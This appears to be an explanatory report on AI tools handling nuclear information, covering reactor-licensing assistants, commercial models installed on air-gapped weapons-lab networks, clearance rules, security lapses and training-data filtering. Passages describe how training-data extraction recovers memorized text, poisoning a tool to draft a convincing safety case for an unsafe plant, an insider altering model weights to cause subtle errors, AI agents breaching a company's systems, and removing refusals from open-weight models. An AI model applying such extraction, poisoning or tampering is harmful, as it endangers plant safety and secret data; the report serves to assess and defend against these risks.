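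Atomic Canyon's later products use private records. In November 2024 the utility PG&E announced that it was installing one of them, Neutron Enterprise, at its Diablo Canyon plant. Nuclear News' *PG&E launches AI solution at Diablo Canyon* (2024) calls this the first on-site use of generative AI at an American nuclear plant. According to The Markup (2025), the plant received eight Nvidia H100 processors to run the software, so PG&E doesn't have to send its documents to an outside company's servers.

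In August 2026 Atomic Canyon and three industry groups opened an assistant called NIVA to the whole US reactor fleet. It combines the models trained on NRC data with private industry information, such as operating records and corrective procedures for equipment, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reported that AI tools had been offered that year for nearly all 94 American reactors and accepted for most of them.

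Microsoft's main partner is Idaho National Laboratory, a Department of Energy (DOE) laboratory that specializes in reactors. They announced their DOE-funded project in July 2025. Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026; the report, not the study plan of the same title) describe a test in which Microsoft's drafting tool wrote one chapter of a safety analysis for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor inside DOME, a real test building at the laboratory. As it wrote, the tool looked up passages in engineering documents that the researchers had uploaded to the laboratory's own area of Microsoft's government cloud, and no model was trained on those documents.

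Safety analysts who read the draft chapter estimated that it would halve the time needed to write the analysis, but nobody timed the work. The original plan was to compare the draft with DOE's approved safety analysis for the same building, but that analysis used an older format, so a section-by-section comparison wasn't possible.

The test also showed a conflict between security and quality. In February 2026 the laboratory's government cloud could run only OpenAI's GPT-4 series. The researchers gave the same task to two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, presumably outside that cloud, and both did better. A company that wants the best draft may therefore be tempted to move its documents out of its most protected system. GPT-5.1 was due to replace the older model in the government cloud, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

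Everstar, another start-up, has a tool that runs on Microsoft's cloud. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (DOE) announced that the tool had converted a DOE safety analysis of the hypothetical reactor into a 208-page draft for the NRC in one day, work that normally takes a team four to six weeks. An expert compared the result to a "Revision 0 document", meaning a first draft, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). DOE next planned a pilot using approved safety analyses from volunteer companies. Data protection will matter much more in that pilot because, unlike the hypothetical reactor, the designs will have owners.

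In October 2026 the NRC issued a rule that makes it easier for applicants to rely on earlier DOE or military approvals of demonstration reactors, so more DOE documents will probably end up in NRC filings. DOE's files can contain Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI), and the NRC publishes much of what applicants send it, so someone has to check a converted document for controlled details before filing it. That person will have a lot to read if a tool produces 200 pages a day.

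The reactor company Westinghouse trained its own model, bertha, on its proprietary nuclear data, according to *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025). Westinghouse already owned the data, so it didn't have to share them with anyone new to train the model, but it now has to guard the model as carefully as the documents. Lloyd's Register, a British company that certifies ships, announced in March 2025 that it would work with Microsoft and use OpenAI's models to analyze old licensing data and draft permits for nuclear technology at sea.

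### What the NRC and DOE allow

The NRC has been cautious with its own use of AI. Its September 2025 strategic plan lists possible uses in license renewals, increases in a plant's power output and reviews of repeated reactor designs. In January 2026 the NRC was still testing ChatGPT Enterprise and Google's Gemini, and it described the expected benefits only for "non-sensitive information". Basia Sall, the agency's deputy chief AI officer, said the testing was "all with public data", according to FedScoop.

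That limit will be harder to keep as the agency moves from tests to real reviews. NRC staff have tried prompts on current applications, for example to sort an application's sections by how closely reviewers need to look at them. Applications often contain trade secrets, so it matters which model the reviewers use and where it runs. The NRC also planned to pilot AI agents in 2026 and to strengthen the security of its AI systems.

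There is strong pressure to go further. In *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, Graham (2026) reported in June that Sall credited AI with shortening reviews. In *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, Dave (2026) projects possible savings of 65% of the time and up to 77% of the labor, and notes that they depend on commitment from both industry and government.

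The NRC held another public workshop in September 2026 on companies' use of AI to write applications, and still described its approach as "evolving". In the meantime, the ordinary rules require applicants to give the NRC complete and accurate information and protect any Safeguards Information (SGI), whatever software wrote the draft.

DOE is much more enthusiastic. In Smith (2026), *DOE Demonstrates AI Tool to Accelerate Nuclear Reactor Licensing*, Rian Bahran, its deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors, said, "Now is the time to move boldly." According to Smith, experts design and validate the results while AI speeds up the drafting. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who also criticized Anthropic's misuse detector, objected that a set of slides about DOE's plans proposed "the elimination of human intervention". In comments that the AI Now Institute republished, she said the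 slides proved that using generative AI for licensing was DOE's own strategy.

DOE also decides what counts as Restricted Data (RD) and UCNI, and it enforces the export rules for reactor technology. It is therefore promoting tools whose use it has to police, but few agencies are better placed to tell companies how those rules apply to AI.

### The AI Now Institute's objections

Khlaaf and the safety engineer Sofia Guerra made the most detailed case against these tools in November 2025. They cite a presentation, published by the NRC, in which Microsoft says generative AI needs "real-time and project specific data" as well as old licensing documents. They conclude that reactor companies and regulators will have to hand over nuclear secrets to AI companies.

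They argue that a model trained on such data will retain some of it, and that attackers could extract it by studying the model's answers. An attacker could also insert false data so that the tool drafts a convincing safety case for an unsafe plant. According to Guerra and Khlaaf, legislators and regulators haven't dealt with the gaps in export controls that such models create, and AI companies don't have the expertise to classify nuclear secrets. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* later called on the federal government to impose that ban.

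The word "secrets" is too strong for most of this material. DOE presumes that information about civilian nuclear power is unclassified, except for uranium enrichment, so an application to build an enrichment plant could contain RD. Guerra and Khlaaf call the knowledge needed for power plants and weapons "analogous", and the two do overlap, but an application for an ordinary power station describes how the operator will keep the fuel cool and the radiation contained, not how to build a bomb.

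A leak from a licensing tool is more likely to expose security plans, export-controlled technology or trade secrets. The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026) for four reactors at Long Mott in Texas, completed in October, is marked "Official Use Only – Proprietary Information". *NRC Documents for Comment* (2026), a list kept by the citizens' group TMIA, includes a June notice about license changes that contain sensitive unclassified information, along with an order on who may see it. These leaks could still do serious harm, because a stolen security plan could help a saboteur and a stolen reactor design could save a competitor years of work.

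### Training on a document and looking it up

Guerra and Khlaaf's argument about retention depends on how a tool uses the documents. A model trained on the documents may memorize passages and repeat them to someone without access to the originals.

Researchers call deliberate attempts to recover memorized text from a model "training-data extraction". They ask the model for a large number of passages, sometimes giving it the opening words of a likely document, and look for signs that an answer is a copy, such as unusually high confidence in every word. In 2020 researchers used this method to recover hundreds of word-for-word passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Guerra and Khlaaf cite similar work on image generators. Text that appears many times in the training data is the easiest to extract. An attacker needs only the model's answers, but without the original document it is hard to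 tell a memorized number from an invented one.

Most of the licensing tools described here look up documents when someone asks a question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In the Idaho test, the software split the documents into chunks, most often 1,200 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), and turned each chunk into a list of numbers representing its meaning. When a user asked for a section, the software found the chunks closest in meaning to the request and added them to the prompt. The model wrote the section from those chunks, and its weights did not change.

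| | Document used for training | Document supplied at the time of use |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content goes | Partly into the weights | Into a searchable database, and into the prompt when relevant |
| Deleting it later | Very hard without training the model again | Possible, if the company also deletes copies and logs |
| Limiting who sees it | Anyone who can use the model may be able to extract it | The software can check permissions before it searches |
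| Likely leaks | Memorized passages or stolen weights | Wrong permissions, logs, or text copied into the wrong draft |

Checking permissions is a big advantage under the nuclear rules. At Idaho, the tool passes the user's login to the laboratory's data warehouse, which treats each request as coming from that person. The same method could keep export-controlled drawings away from a foreign employee while letting an American colleague search them. A model trained on the drawings can't reliably make that distinction.

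Even with retrieval, a vendor that hosts the model on its servers receives every passage in the prompt and may keep it in a log. Sinha Roy and colleagues also report that the Idaho drafts contained leftover instructions and pieces of conversation between the tool's software agents. These leftovers only made the drafts untidy. But applicants often prepare public and confidential versions of the same document, and a tool that leaves its own notes in a draft might also leave trade secrets in the public version.

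### Where the criticism still holds

The export control objection is strongest for models trained on controlled technology. DOE's export regulation, Part 810, already covers uploading a reactor design to an AI service whose foreign staff can read it. It is much less clear whether the weights of a model like bertha count as controlled technology, or whether each answer to a foreign customer is a separate export. Westinghouse can ask DOE for a binding interpretation, but a smaller company might not realize that Part 810 could apply to its model.

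An AI company can't judge what is sensitive, and it usually doesn't have to, because its customers and the government do that. The company mainly has to keep a document's markings with its text in the chunks, the prompt and the draft. Idaho's researchers scored their drafts for accuracy and citations, and a check for lost markings would also be useful.

The lack of expertise matters more when a tool creates new information. NIVA searches operating experience from many plants so that engineers can learn from one another's equipment failures. A similar search could produce a list of weak points across the whole fleet, even though no single record contains one. If leaking that list would make sabotage significantly more likely, the list could be SGI as soon as the tool generated it. The user would see no SGI label, and the vendor's programmers probably wouldn't recognize the problem.

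Vendors and laboratories respond mostly by saying where the data is kept. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Atomic Canyon's platform searches a plant's private servers and retrieves the answer "without leaking sensitive data". Oak Ridge's 2025 agreement with the company also promises stronger cybersecurity for sensitive nuclear information. Quartz reports that Microsoft's tool automates report drafting and doesn't make safety judgments.

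Trey Lauderdale, who founded Atomic Canyon, told Axios that the nuclear industry has too few workers to expand as planned without AI. He has also argued that nuclear companies share data more freely than most, and quoted a saying he often hears: "An accident at any plant is an accident at every plant" (Power Magazine).

The reply about location is a good answer to the claim that customers must hand over their data, since Diablo Canyon has the hardware to run its tool on site and Idaho kept control of its storage. It is weaker for NIVA, which must combine records from many companies to be useful. Sharing lessons with other operators is also different from putting them in a start-up's software. A vendor's assurance that nothing leaks is weak evidence until someone independent has tried to break into the system.

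Guerra and Khlaaf worry even more about accuracy, because a small mistake in a safety analysis could contribute to an accident. In the Idaho test, Microsoft's tool gave the containment building's leak limit as 10,500 cubic centimeters per second instead of 5,500. It also described emergency cooling that the reactor didn't have. It averaged 2.5 out of 5 on four measures of quality, compared with 3.3 for GPT-5.2 and 5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both newer models got the leak limit right, but GPT-5.2 left out the system that shuts the reactor down in an emergency. These scores come from a single section, and models have improved since then. Much of the AI Now report's evidence is about models from 2024 and early 2025, so the report overstates how often current models fail. Its warning that reviewers tend to trust fluent text still applies, perhaps more so now that errors are rarer and harder to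 notice.

### Models that stay inside the plant

A nuclear company could avoid most of the problems with vendors by running everything on its own computers. Anwar, de Costa and colleagues (2025), from the Canadian utility Ontario Power Generation and Dalhousie University, tried a small version of this. *Towards Secure and Private Language Models for Nuclear Power Plants* describes how they trained a model from scratch on a laptop with a single graphics processor. Their only source was *Essential CANDU*, a free textbook of more than 20 chapters about Canada's main type of reactor. They trained the model on about 80% of the text, going through it 20 times, and used the rest to check the model.

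The model was about the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It could process only 256 tokens at once, too few for even one of the 1,200-token chunks in the Idaho test. When the researchers gave it the beginnings of sentences, it continued them with real nuclear terms such as "decay reactions", but the text usually stopped making sense after a few words. The researchers described the output as far from fluent and did not measure whether it was correct.

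The experiment shows that a utility can train a language model without a cloud provider, but the resulting model isn't useful yet. The experiment also didn't test security. The researchers used no plant data and only proposed that others could repeat the work on computers cut off from outside networks. If a plant trained such a model on its own confidential records, 20 passes through a small collection would make memorization quite likely. An outside company would never see the records, but an employee without permission to read them might be able to extract them from the model.

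Anwar and colleagues suggest starting with an existing small model next time and training it further on nuclear texts. For confidential documents, downloading a capable open-weight model and letting it look up the plant's files, without training it further, would be safer. This setup could also meet the rules for SGI if it ran on a computer with no outside connection. The plant would have to buy the hardware, install updates by hand and find a separate way to bring in other plants' operating experience, which is one of the main reasons to use NIVA.

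## 2025 and 2026: commercial AI inside the nuclear weapons laboratories

The three US weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, can't send Restricted Data (RD) to an AI company's ordinary servers, so the company gives them a copy of its commercial model, which the public can't download. A nuclear plant that wants to keep its files private can do something similar by running a downloadable model on its own computers.

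### How the model reaches the data

A model's weights are files, and a computer that has them and the software to run them can answer questions without contacting the company that made the model. The company copies the weights and software onto storage drives. The files then go onto a computer on a laboratory network with an "air gap", which means the network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. People with the right clearances type questions on that network, and the questions and answers stay there.

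OpenAI delivered its o3 model to Los Alamos in May 2025. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes a Vox passage in which a company representative arrived with armed security, carrying the weights in locked metal briefcases. The guards were protecting OpenAI's secrets, since the briefcases held nothing that belonged to the government. Anyone who stole the weights could have run one of the company's best models without paying OpenAI or going through its filters.

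As with the reactor licensing tools, a model that only looks up documents doesn't store them in its weights. If a laboratory trained the model further on weapons data, the new weights might be classified matter, and OpenAI could not simply copy the improved model back to its own systems.

Brandon Williams, who heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), said in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (September 2026) that the laboratories had licensed a leading commercial model with "guardrails" specially configured for national security work. He said only the US government can see what the model produces on the classified computers. He did not explain how the guardrails differ from those on the public version. They presumably refuse less, because the people who maintain warheads need a model that will discuss them.

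A developer gives up much of its control when its model runs on an isolated network. It can't run a misuse detector on conversations it never receives or check whether users are following its terms. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about what the government could do with Claude. To hold the government to such limits on an isolated network, a company would have to rely mostly on its contract and on what officials told it. Corrections are also slow because someone has to carry every new version into the building.

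Classification is simpler inside a laboratory than outside because the work is done for the government. If a model there combines facts into something new about weapons, the director of the Department of Energy's (DOE's) Office of Classification can therefore decide whether the result is Restricted Data (RD), and nobody has to ask whether the user or the developer privately generated it. A trained classifier still has to review documents written with the model's help, because the model has no authority to mark them.

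### What a company needs

The requirements depend on whether the company's employees will see classified information.

| The company's role | What its employees could see | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a copy of the model that laboratory staff install and run | No classified data | Possibly no clearances |
| Sending engineers to install or repair the model on a classified computer | Prompts, answers and error logs | A facility clearance for the company and personal clearances for the engineers |
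| Running a cloud that holds Secret RD | Potentially the stored data, if they administer the system | A facility clearance and Q clearances |

A company could in principle stay in the first row, but software often fails on an unfamiliar supercomputer, and the people best able to fix it usually work for the developer. OpenAI also promised to provide researchers with security clearances to advise on nuclear security projects, according to Particle News' *OpenAI partners with US national labs to advance AI in national security*.

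A facility clearance is the government's decision that a company, as distinct from its employees, may have access to classified information. DOE can require one even if the company keeps no classified information in its own offices and its engineers work only at the laboratory. The senior managers who control the company normally need personal clearances too, although some can formally exclude themselves from the classified work.

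Personal clearances are tied to a job. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lost his when he resigned in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang said he wasn't sure if he still has security clearance* (2026). He had not regained it by December 4, 11 days after Nvidia reinstated him. *Jensen Huang Reportedly Had a Q-Level Nuclear Security Clearance* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) cites a CNN report that DOE gave him a Q clearance through Los Alamos in 2019 and that he held it until March 2026. The dates don't match, but both reports could be right if he held a different clearance after March.

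The government also reviews foreign ownership, control or influence. The company fills in a form about its foreign shareholders, directors, debts and income, and has to report, for example, any foreign owner with 5% or more of its voting shares. This affects AI developers because they have raised large sums abroad. SoftBank, a Japanese company, has been one of OpenAI's largest investors, and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic.

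A company with foreign investors can still be eligible for classified work. If an investor has little power, the company's board may only need to pass a resolution barring the investor from classified matters. If the investor could control the company, the government can require that American citizens with clearances vote the investor's shares. Federal law is much stricter about companies that a foreign government controls, which generally can't get contracts requiring access to RD without a waiver.

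The company then needs a contract, because DOE's access permits for private industry exclude weapons information. DOE's usual security terms require contractors to follow its classification rules, have trained classifiers review documents that may be secret, and pass the same duties to subcontractors. DOE can fine a contractor that breaks its rules on safeguarding or classifying RD. DOE's definition of a contractor includes parent companies and affiliates, according to eCFR, the official online federal regulations. DOE's enforcement policy, reproduced by FindLaw, extends the fines to subcontractors and suppliers. This matters because a private contractor, Triad National Security, manages Los Alamos, so an AI company could work there without signing anything with DOE.

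### What the laboratories have installed

Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a partnership with OpenAI in January 2025. It planned to install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, its newest supercomputer, and move the machine to a classified network. The Decoder reported that about 15,000 scientists at the three weapons laboratories planned to use the models for work ranging from medical research to protecting power grids.

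After the weights arrived in May, scientists first used o3 for general research. By August 28 it was running on the classified network, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). The laboratory called this the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on a government machine like Venado, and it listed plutonium aging among the subjects it would study. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, so its scientists depend on simulations and smaller experiments to find out whether old warheads still work.

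Scientists took to the model quickly. Gary Grider of Los Alamos told Vox, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." Staff also said that AI was approaching hard problems in unexpected ways, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026). These are impressions from people who like the tool, and they don't show how often its answers were right. But a laboratory can check this better than most places, because its scientists can compare answers with classified test data.

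Vox also wrote that the chatbot "now has access" to some of the country's most sensitive weapons data. This could mislead readers, because the network holds that data but the model can read only what users type or what the laboratory's software retrieves for it.

#### The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, President Trump ordered DOE to start the Genesis Mission, a program to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and run AI on them for research. DOE has 17 national laboratories, most of which do not design weapons. Vox put the initial funding at $320 million and quoted the program's goal of doubling the "productivity and impact" of American science and engineering within a decade.

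For the weapons program, Williams expects Genesis to improve warhead designs, find new materials and speed up production, partly by using the government's classified data. He also wants to be able to develop specialized new weapons quickly in response to other countries. This work goes well beyond studying how plutonium ages, but he distinguishes it from decisions to use nuclear weapons, which only the president can make.

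Genesis becomes more useful as it connects more data, which is hard to reconcile with the compartments that General Groves enforced. Permission checks can keep people out of files they don't need, but a search across several laboratories, like NIVA's search across many power plants, could still produce information more sensitive than any of its sources.

#### Aires Tide

NNSA's first public demonstration of Genesis was Aires Tide, a test vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. Engineers at the three laboratories and a factory in Kansas City designed it with AI and made it with 3D printing. They used Venado and El Capitan, a Livermore supercomputer among the world's fastest. In May 2026 they dropped the vehicle twice from 32,000 feet over an Army range in Utah, and NNSA called both tests successful.

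NNSA (2026) announced that it had developed the vehicle "15 times cheaper and seven times faster" than with traditional manufacturing. Taken literally, that means one-fifteenth of the cost and one-seventh of the time. NNSA did not publish the actual costs or describe the older project it used for comparison. Some of the savings must have come from 3D printing, so the figures don't show how much the AI contributed.

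Williams identifies the AI only as a leading commercial model. The project shows that engineers can use such a model on classified computers to help design something that flies. It is weak evidence that the model could help design warheads, which need nuclear materials and parts that must keep working for decades. The laboratories also can't test warheads with a drop like the one over Utah.

#### A cloud for Secret Restricted Data

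On June 30, 2026, NNSA opened a cloud, set up with Amazon Web Services, that can hold Secret RD. According to NNSA (2026), it is the first cloud approved for such data agency-wide. It connects laboratories and factories across the country so that the people who design a part and the people who make it can use the same tools. NNSA chose it to run its first Genesis projects.

The cloud involves a commercial company more deeply than the installation on Venado does. OpenAI could hand over its weights and leave, but a cloud needs constant maintenance, and the administrators of an ordinary cloud can often access customers' data. NNSA did not explain in its announcement how much of the work Amazon's employees do, but it promised to keep "boundaries" between users. Amazon has long run classified systems for the government, including the top-secret one on which NNSA tested Claude.

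#### Agents

An AI agent is a model that can take a series of actions by itself, such as searching files, running a simulation and using the result to plan the next one. By December 2026, DOE was already deploying agents across its national laboratories and working toward a broader network, according to Darío Gil, its undersecretary for science, cited in *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* (Dille, 2026). Gil was speaking about the national laboratories in general, so his remarks don't establish that agents were handling weapons data.

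If AI agents work on a classified network, someone has to decide what they can access. The obvious rule would be to give an agent no more access than the person who started it. That rule becomes harder to enforce when agents pass work to one another, because an agent working for someone with broad access could include a secret in a summary for someone who isn't allowed to see it. Laboratories already log who opened which file. With agents, they would also need to record whom an agent opened a file for and where the contents went.

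### Are AI companies secure enough?

Two incidents in the fall of 2026 raised doubts about the companies' own security. On October 9 an OpenAI engineer was arrested on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). OpenAI found no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, and the engineer pleaded not guilty.

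In the other incident, researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another firm's software in less than 12 hours, and had reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's program for outside testers. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

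Neither company's business systems should contain RD, so these incidents are weak evidence about whether weapons data are safe at Los Alamos. They are better evidence of the risks involving the companies' employees. Salary records and internal messages could help a foreign intelligence service work out who visits the laboratories and who might need money. If the charge against the engineer is true, it would also show that an employee can be the threat, which is why the government investigates people before it clears them.

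An attacker could also tamper with a model before it reaches the laboratory. An air gap keeps the model from sending secrets out, but it doesn't stop someone at the company from altering the weights so that the model makes subtle mistakes on certain problems. Such changes can be very hard to find. The laboratories can test a model on problems they have already solved. They can also check that the files they received match the ones the company meant to send, but the files would still match if an insider had altered the originals.

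Theft is a separate concern. A stolen copy of a public model would contain no RD. Theft of the government's version might be more dangerous if the developer had trained it to refuse less, so the developer should protect that version more carefully than the public model.

### The government's own lapses

The government also has trouble keeping classified information on the right computers. In September 2025, the Department of Energy opened an investigation into classified work on unapproved systems at the Special Technologies Laboratory, an NNSA site in Santa Barbara, California (Department of Energy, 2025). The contractor that runs the site had discovered the problem in March 2024 and reported the incident closed that August, but did not tell DOE's intelligence office it was closed until February 2025. DOE's letter announcing the investigation made no finding of fault against the contractor.

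The Russian news item *В США выявили опасные нарушения при обработке секретных ядерных данных* (AiF, October 2026) reported that employees of an American laboratory had processed secret nuclear information on unsuitable computers. This could be the Santa Barbara case, but the resemblance doesn't prove it. The DOE letter is much better evidence of what happened at Santa Barbara, though it leaves out how much information was involved and whether anyone unauthorized saw it.

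The Department of Energy lists enforcement documents from 2023 and 2024 about more ordinary cases: a Bluetooth device in a secure area at Sandia, repeated problems with unauthorized items at Los Alamos, and compromised lock combinations at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee. In December 2025 Williams warned NNSA employees about spreading classified information. He wrote that it saddened him to have to send the message, according to *NNSA head Williams 'saddened' by compromise of classified info, according to memo* (Salem, 2025).

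In April 2025, NPR's *DOGE employees gain accounts on classified networks holding nuclear secrets* reported that two members of Elon Musk's government cost-cutting team had accounts on networks with details of nuclear weapons. Neither seemed to have worked with nuclear weapons or classified information before. DOE first denied that they had accessed the networks, then acknowledged the accounts but said the two had never used them. An account alone doesn't give access to every file, but it is strange to create one for someone who has no need to know the information on the network.

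DOE's inspector general told the department in December 2025 that it had no department-wide framework for governing AI and cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk. The inspector general's March 2026 *Management Letter* describes 33 cybersecurity findings about unclassified systems, 13 of which repeated earlier findings.

NNSA also has fewer people to do the checking. *National Nuclear Security Administration*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditors at GAO, describes the agency's workload as its largest since the Cold War. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that NNSA has lost more employees than it gained in its recent hiring, and has cut back its oversight of nuclear material security as a result. An agency short of inspectors for plutonium may also struggle to find them for computer networks, though the work is different.

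### Breaches elsewhere and the isolated network

Comparing these publicly known incidents can't show whether AI companies are more or less secure than the government. DOE publishes many of its enforcement cases, while companies can keep most small lapses to themselves, and both would probably keep quiet about a serious intrusion into a classified system. No break-in to the classified networks has become public, but that doesn't show that none has happened.

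The intrusion by Cathedral's agents is weak evidence about Venado's security, because they got in through outside software connected to Anthropic's systems, a route that an air gap is designed to remove. The Santa Barbara case is more relevant, because Venado's air gap can't protect classified information that someone writes about on an ordinary computer.

Good AI could make that kind of lapse either more common or less common. Scientists who depend on a model may be tempted to use a newer one on an unclassified computer, leaving out what they think is secret. They could easily misjudge what is secret, and DOE's own training discourages people from making such judgments. A capable model on the classified network removes much of the temptation, but only if the laboratory keeps it reasonably up to date.

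In the fall of 2026, the Air Force discovered that hackers had reached the control system of Cloud One, which hosts most of its computer systems. *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship cloud computing platform* (Oliveira, 2026) cites a source who compared that control system to a universal remote, although it was unclear whether the hackers had taken any data. NNSA's cloud holds more sensitive information and should be much harder to reach from outside. But it connects many sites, so an insider or intruder who gained control of it could do more damage than they could at a single laboratory.

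The AI companies' security seems good enough for an arrangement like the one on Venado, mainly because they have so little to do. They have to deliver an unaltered model and send trustworthy engineers, but they never have to store a nuclear secret. Their security would matter much more if a laboratory wanted a developer to train a model on RD. The developer's best tools and most of its researchers are in ordinary offices and data centers, so it would have to move some of them behind the air gap or leave the training to the laboratory.

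## 2025 and 2026: how developers handle nuclear information, and what has been proposed

Most AI developers don't have the isolated networks or cleared staff of a weapons laboratory. They still have to keep their models from giving dangerous nuclear answers and decide what to do when a model seems to have given one. Most of the published research is about the earliest stage, choosing the training data.

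### Removing text from the training data

Developers can remove dangerous documents from training data so that a model has less hazardous information to output. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it filtered out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", for the open-weight model it released in August 2025, using filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, told Fortune that the big companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. Some developers have done very little of this filtering. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes removing personal data and sexual content, but leaves filters for specific harms to future work.

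Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, included nuclear text in their experiment at Anthropic. They used a classifier to find harmful CBRN documents, removed them, and trained new models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge was 33.7% without the filter and 30.8% with it. The researchers reported this as a 33% reduction because they measured accuracy relative to random guessing. If guessing gets 25%, as it does with four choices per question, the margin over chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose hardly changed.

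The unfiltered model did not do much better than guessing, so filtering could remove little dangerous knowledge. The overall figure also doesn't show either model's knowledge of nuclear weapons specifically.

The best evidence that the effects of filtering last comes from biology. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. They used simple rules to flag suspicious documents and a trained classifier to check them. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation required, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the filtered models resisted relearning it for as many as 10,000 training steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers add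 after the main training, usually fail within a few dozen steps. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information that it found with a search tool.

A nuclear filter probably would not work as well. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) leaves open whether results from language models hold even for models of proteins, and nuclear weapons are further still from what those results covered. Much of what a biologist needs to know comes from laboratory work and is hard to deduce, whereas a good deal of weapons physics follows from general physics and mathematics, which no developer would delete. The three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment started from that kind of knowledge. A developer also doesn't know exactly which nuclear facts to remove, because the government keeps the list secret.

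A nuclear filter would be most useful against leaked documents. If a developer removes a leaked secret report before training, the model can't memorize it, and memorized secrets are the clearest case in which weights might count as classified.

The loss of useful knowledge is also harder to estimate than these experiments suggest. They measured general abilities, but the people most likely to notice a nuclear filter are reactor engineers, doctors who use isotopes and arms control researchers. Developers could preserve more of what these people need by removing single words or passages instead of whole documents, as Rathi and Radford (2026) did in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They found that filtering weakened larger models more than smaller ones in the subject they removed, although their largest model had only 1.8 billion weights. They also think a developer could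 later train dual-use material back in at reasonable cost, while an outsider would find this quite expensive.

Another technique confines the risky knowledge to a small part of the model, which the developer removes before release. The developer can keep the complete version for trusted users, such as a weapons laboratory.

*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that governments could use the same methods to erase facts they dislike. Keyword filters work well for removing particular historical events, and anyone who filters a widely used public data set also affects the models that other people train on it. This is a risk with nuclear text because reports on accidents and radioactive waste use many of the same words as sensitive documents. A developer could reduce the risk by publishing the categories it removes and letting outsiders check samples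 of the deleted text. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* page notes that none of the companies that report filtering describe how they do it.

### Refusals and the release of weights

Developers also train their models to refuse requests for help with weapons. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add other protections, such as Anthropic's misuse detector. Users can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, so the developer has to test the model without refusals before publishing it.

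The developers of Apertus, a family of open-weight models, did this for chemical and other weapons that someone might try to make at home. Versions without refusals gave realistic-looking recipes, but none of the recipes examined was complete enough to use or went beyond what was already on the web. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers left out nuclear weapons because the parts are so hard to obtain, assemble and deliver.

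That is a sensible reason for a medium-sized model and an attacker working at home. It is less convincing for a foreign government, which may be able to get the parts. It also doesn't answer the legal question, because information can be Restricted Data (RD) even if the reader could never build anything.

Companies that include nuclear weapons in their safety rules don't always test for them separately. A model crosses Amazon's threshold if it gives a non-expert enough interactive help, beyond what public tools offer, to reliably produce and use any CBRN weapon. But the test of hazardous knowledge in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) consists of 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, so a good result provides little evidence about nuclear weapons.

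Researchers can test nuclear risks without touching weapon design. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a nuclear scenario for non-experts whose steps include choosing a target, acquiring resources, transporting them and crossing a border. Researchers without security clearances can run such a study. It measures a model's help with smuggling more than its help with physics, but a small group may need more help with smuggling.

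### Test results and flagged conversations

Developers publish much less about which employees may read a worrying nuclear answer. In Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the government settles this by withholding the details from the company. For tests a company runs itself, the best example to follow is probably how Anthropic and OpenAI handled their cryptography discoveries, which they let only a small group see.

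Companies also have to decide how long to keep conversations that their systems flag. Anthropic's 2025 privacy rules let it keep flagged conversations for up to two years, and the scores its classifiers gave them for up to seven. Investigators need old conversations to notice someone who asks one suspicious question a month. But someone could steal the stored copies of dangerous answers. Keeping the scores for longer than the text is a good compromise, since a score contains no information about weapons.

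The government's rules don't fit this kind of storage. Under Part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations, people must treat a document that may contain RD as a "working paper" and protect it at the highest level it might need. A working paper that contains RD needs a proper review after 180 days. A company following Anthropic's two-year limit could keep such a conversation four times as long without anyone qualified reading it.

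### A worked example

Suppose a tester at a small company with no government contract asks a model to combine some public physics papers. The answer seems to explain part of how a weapon works, and the tester has never seen the information put together this way. The answer is quite likely wrong or already well known, but the tester can't tell.

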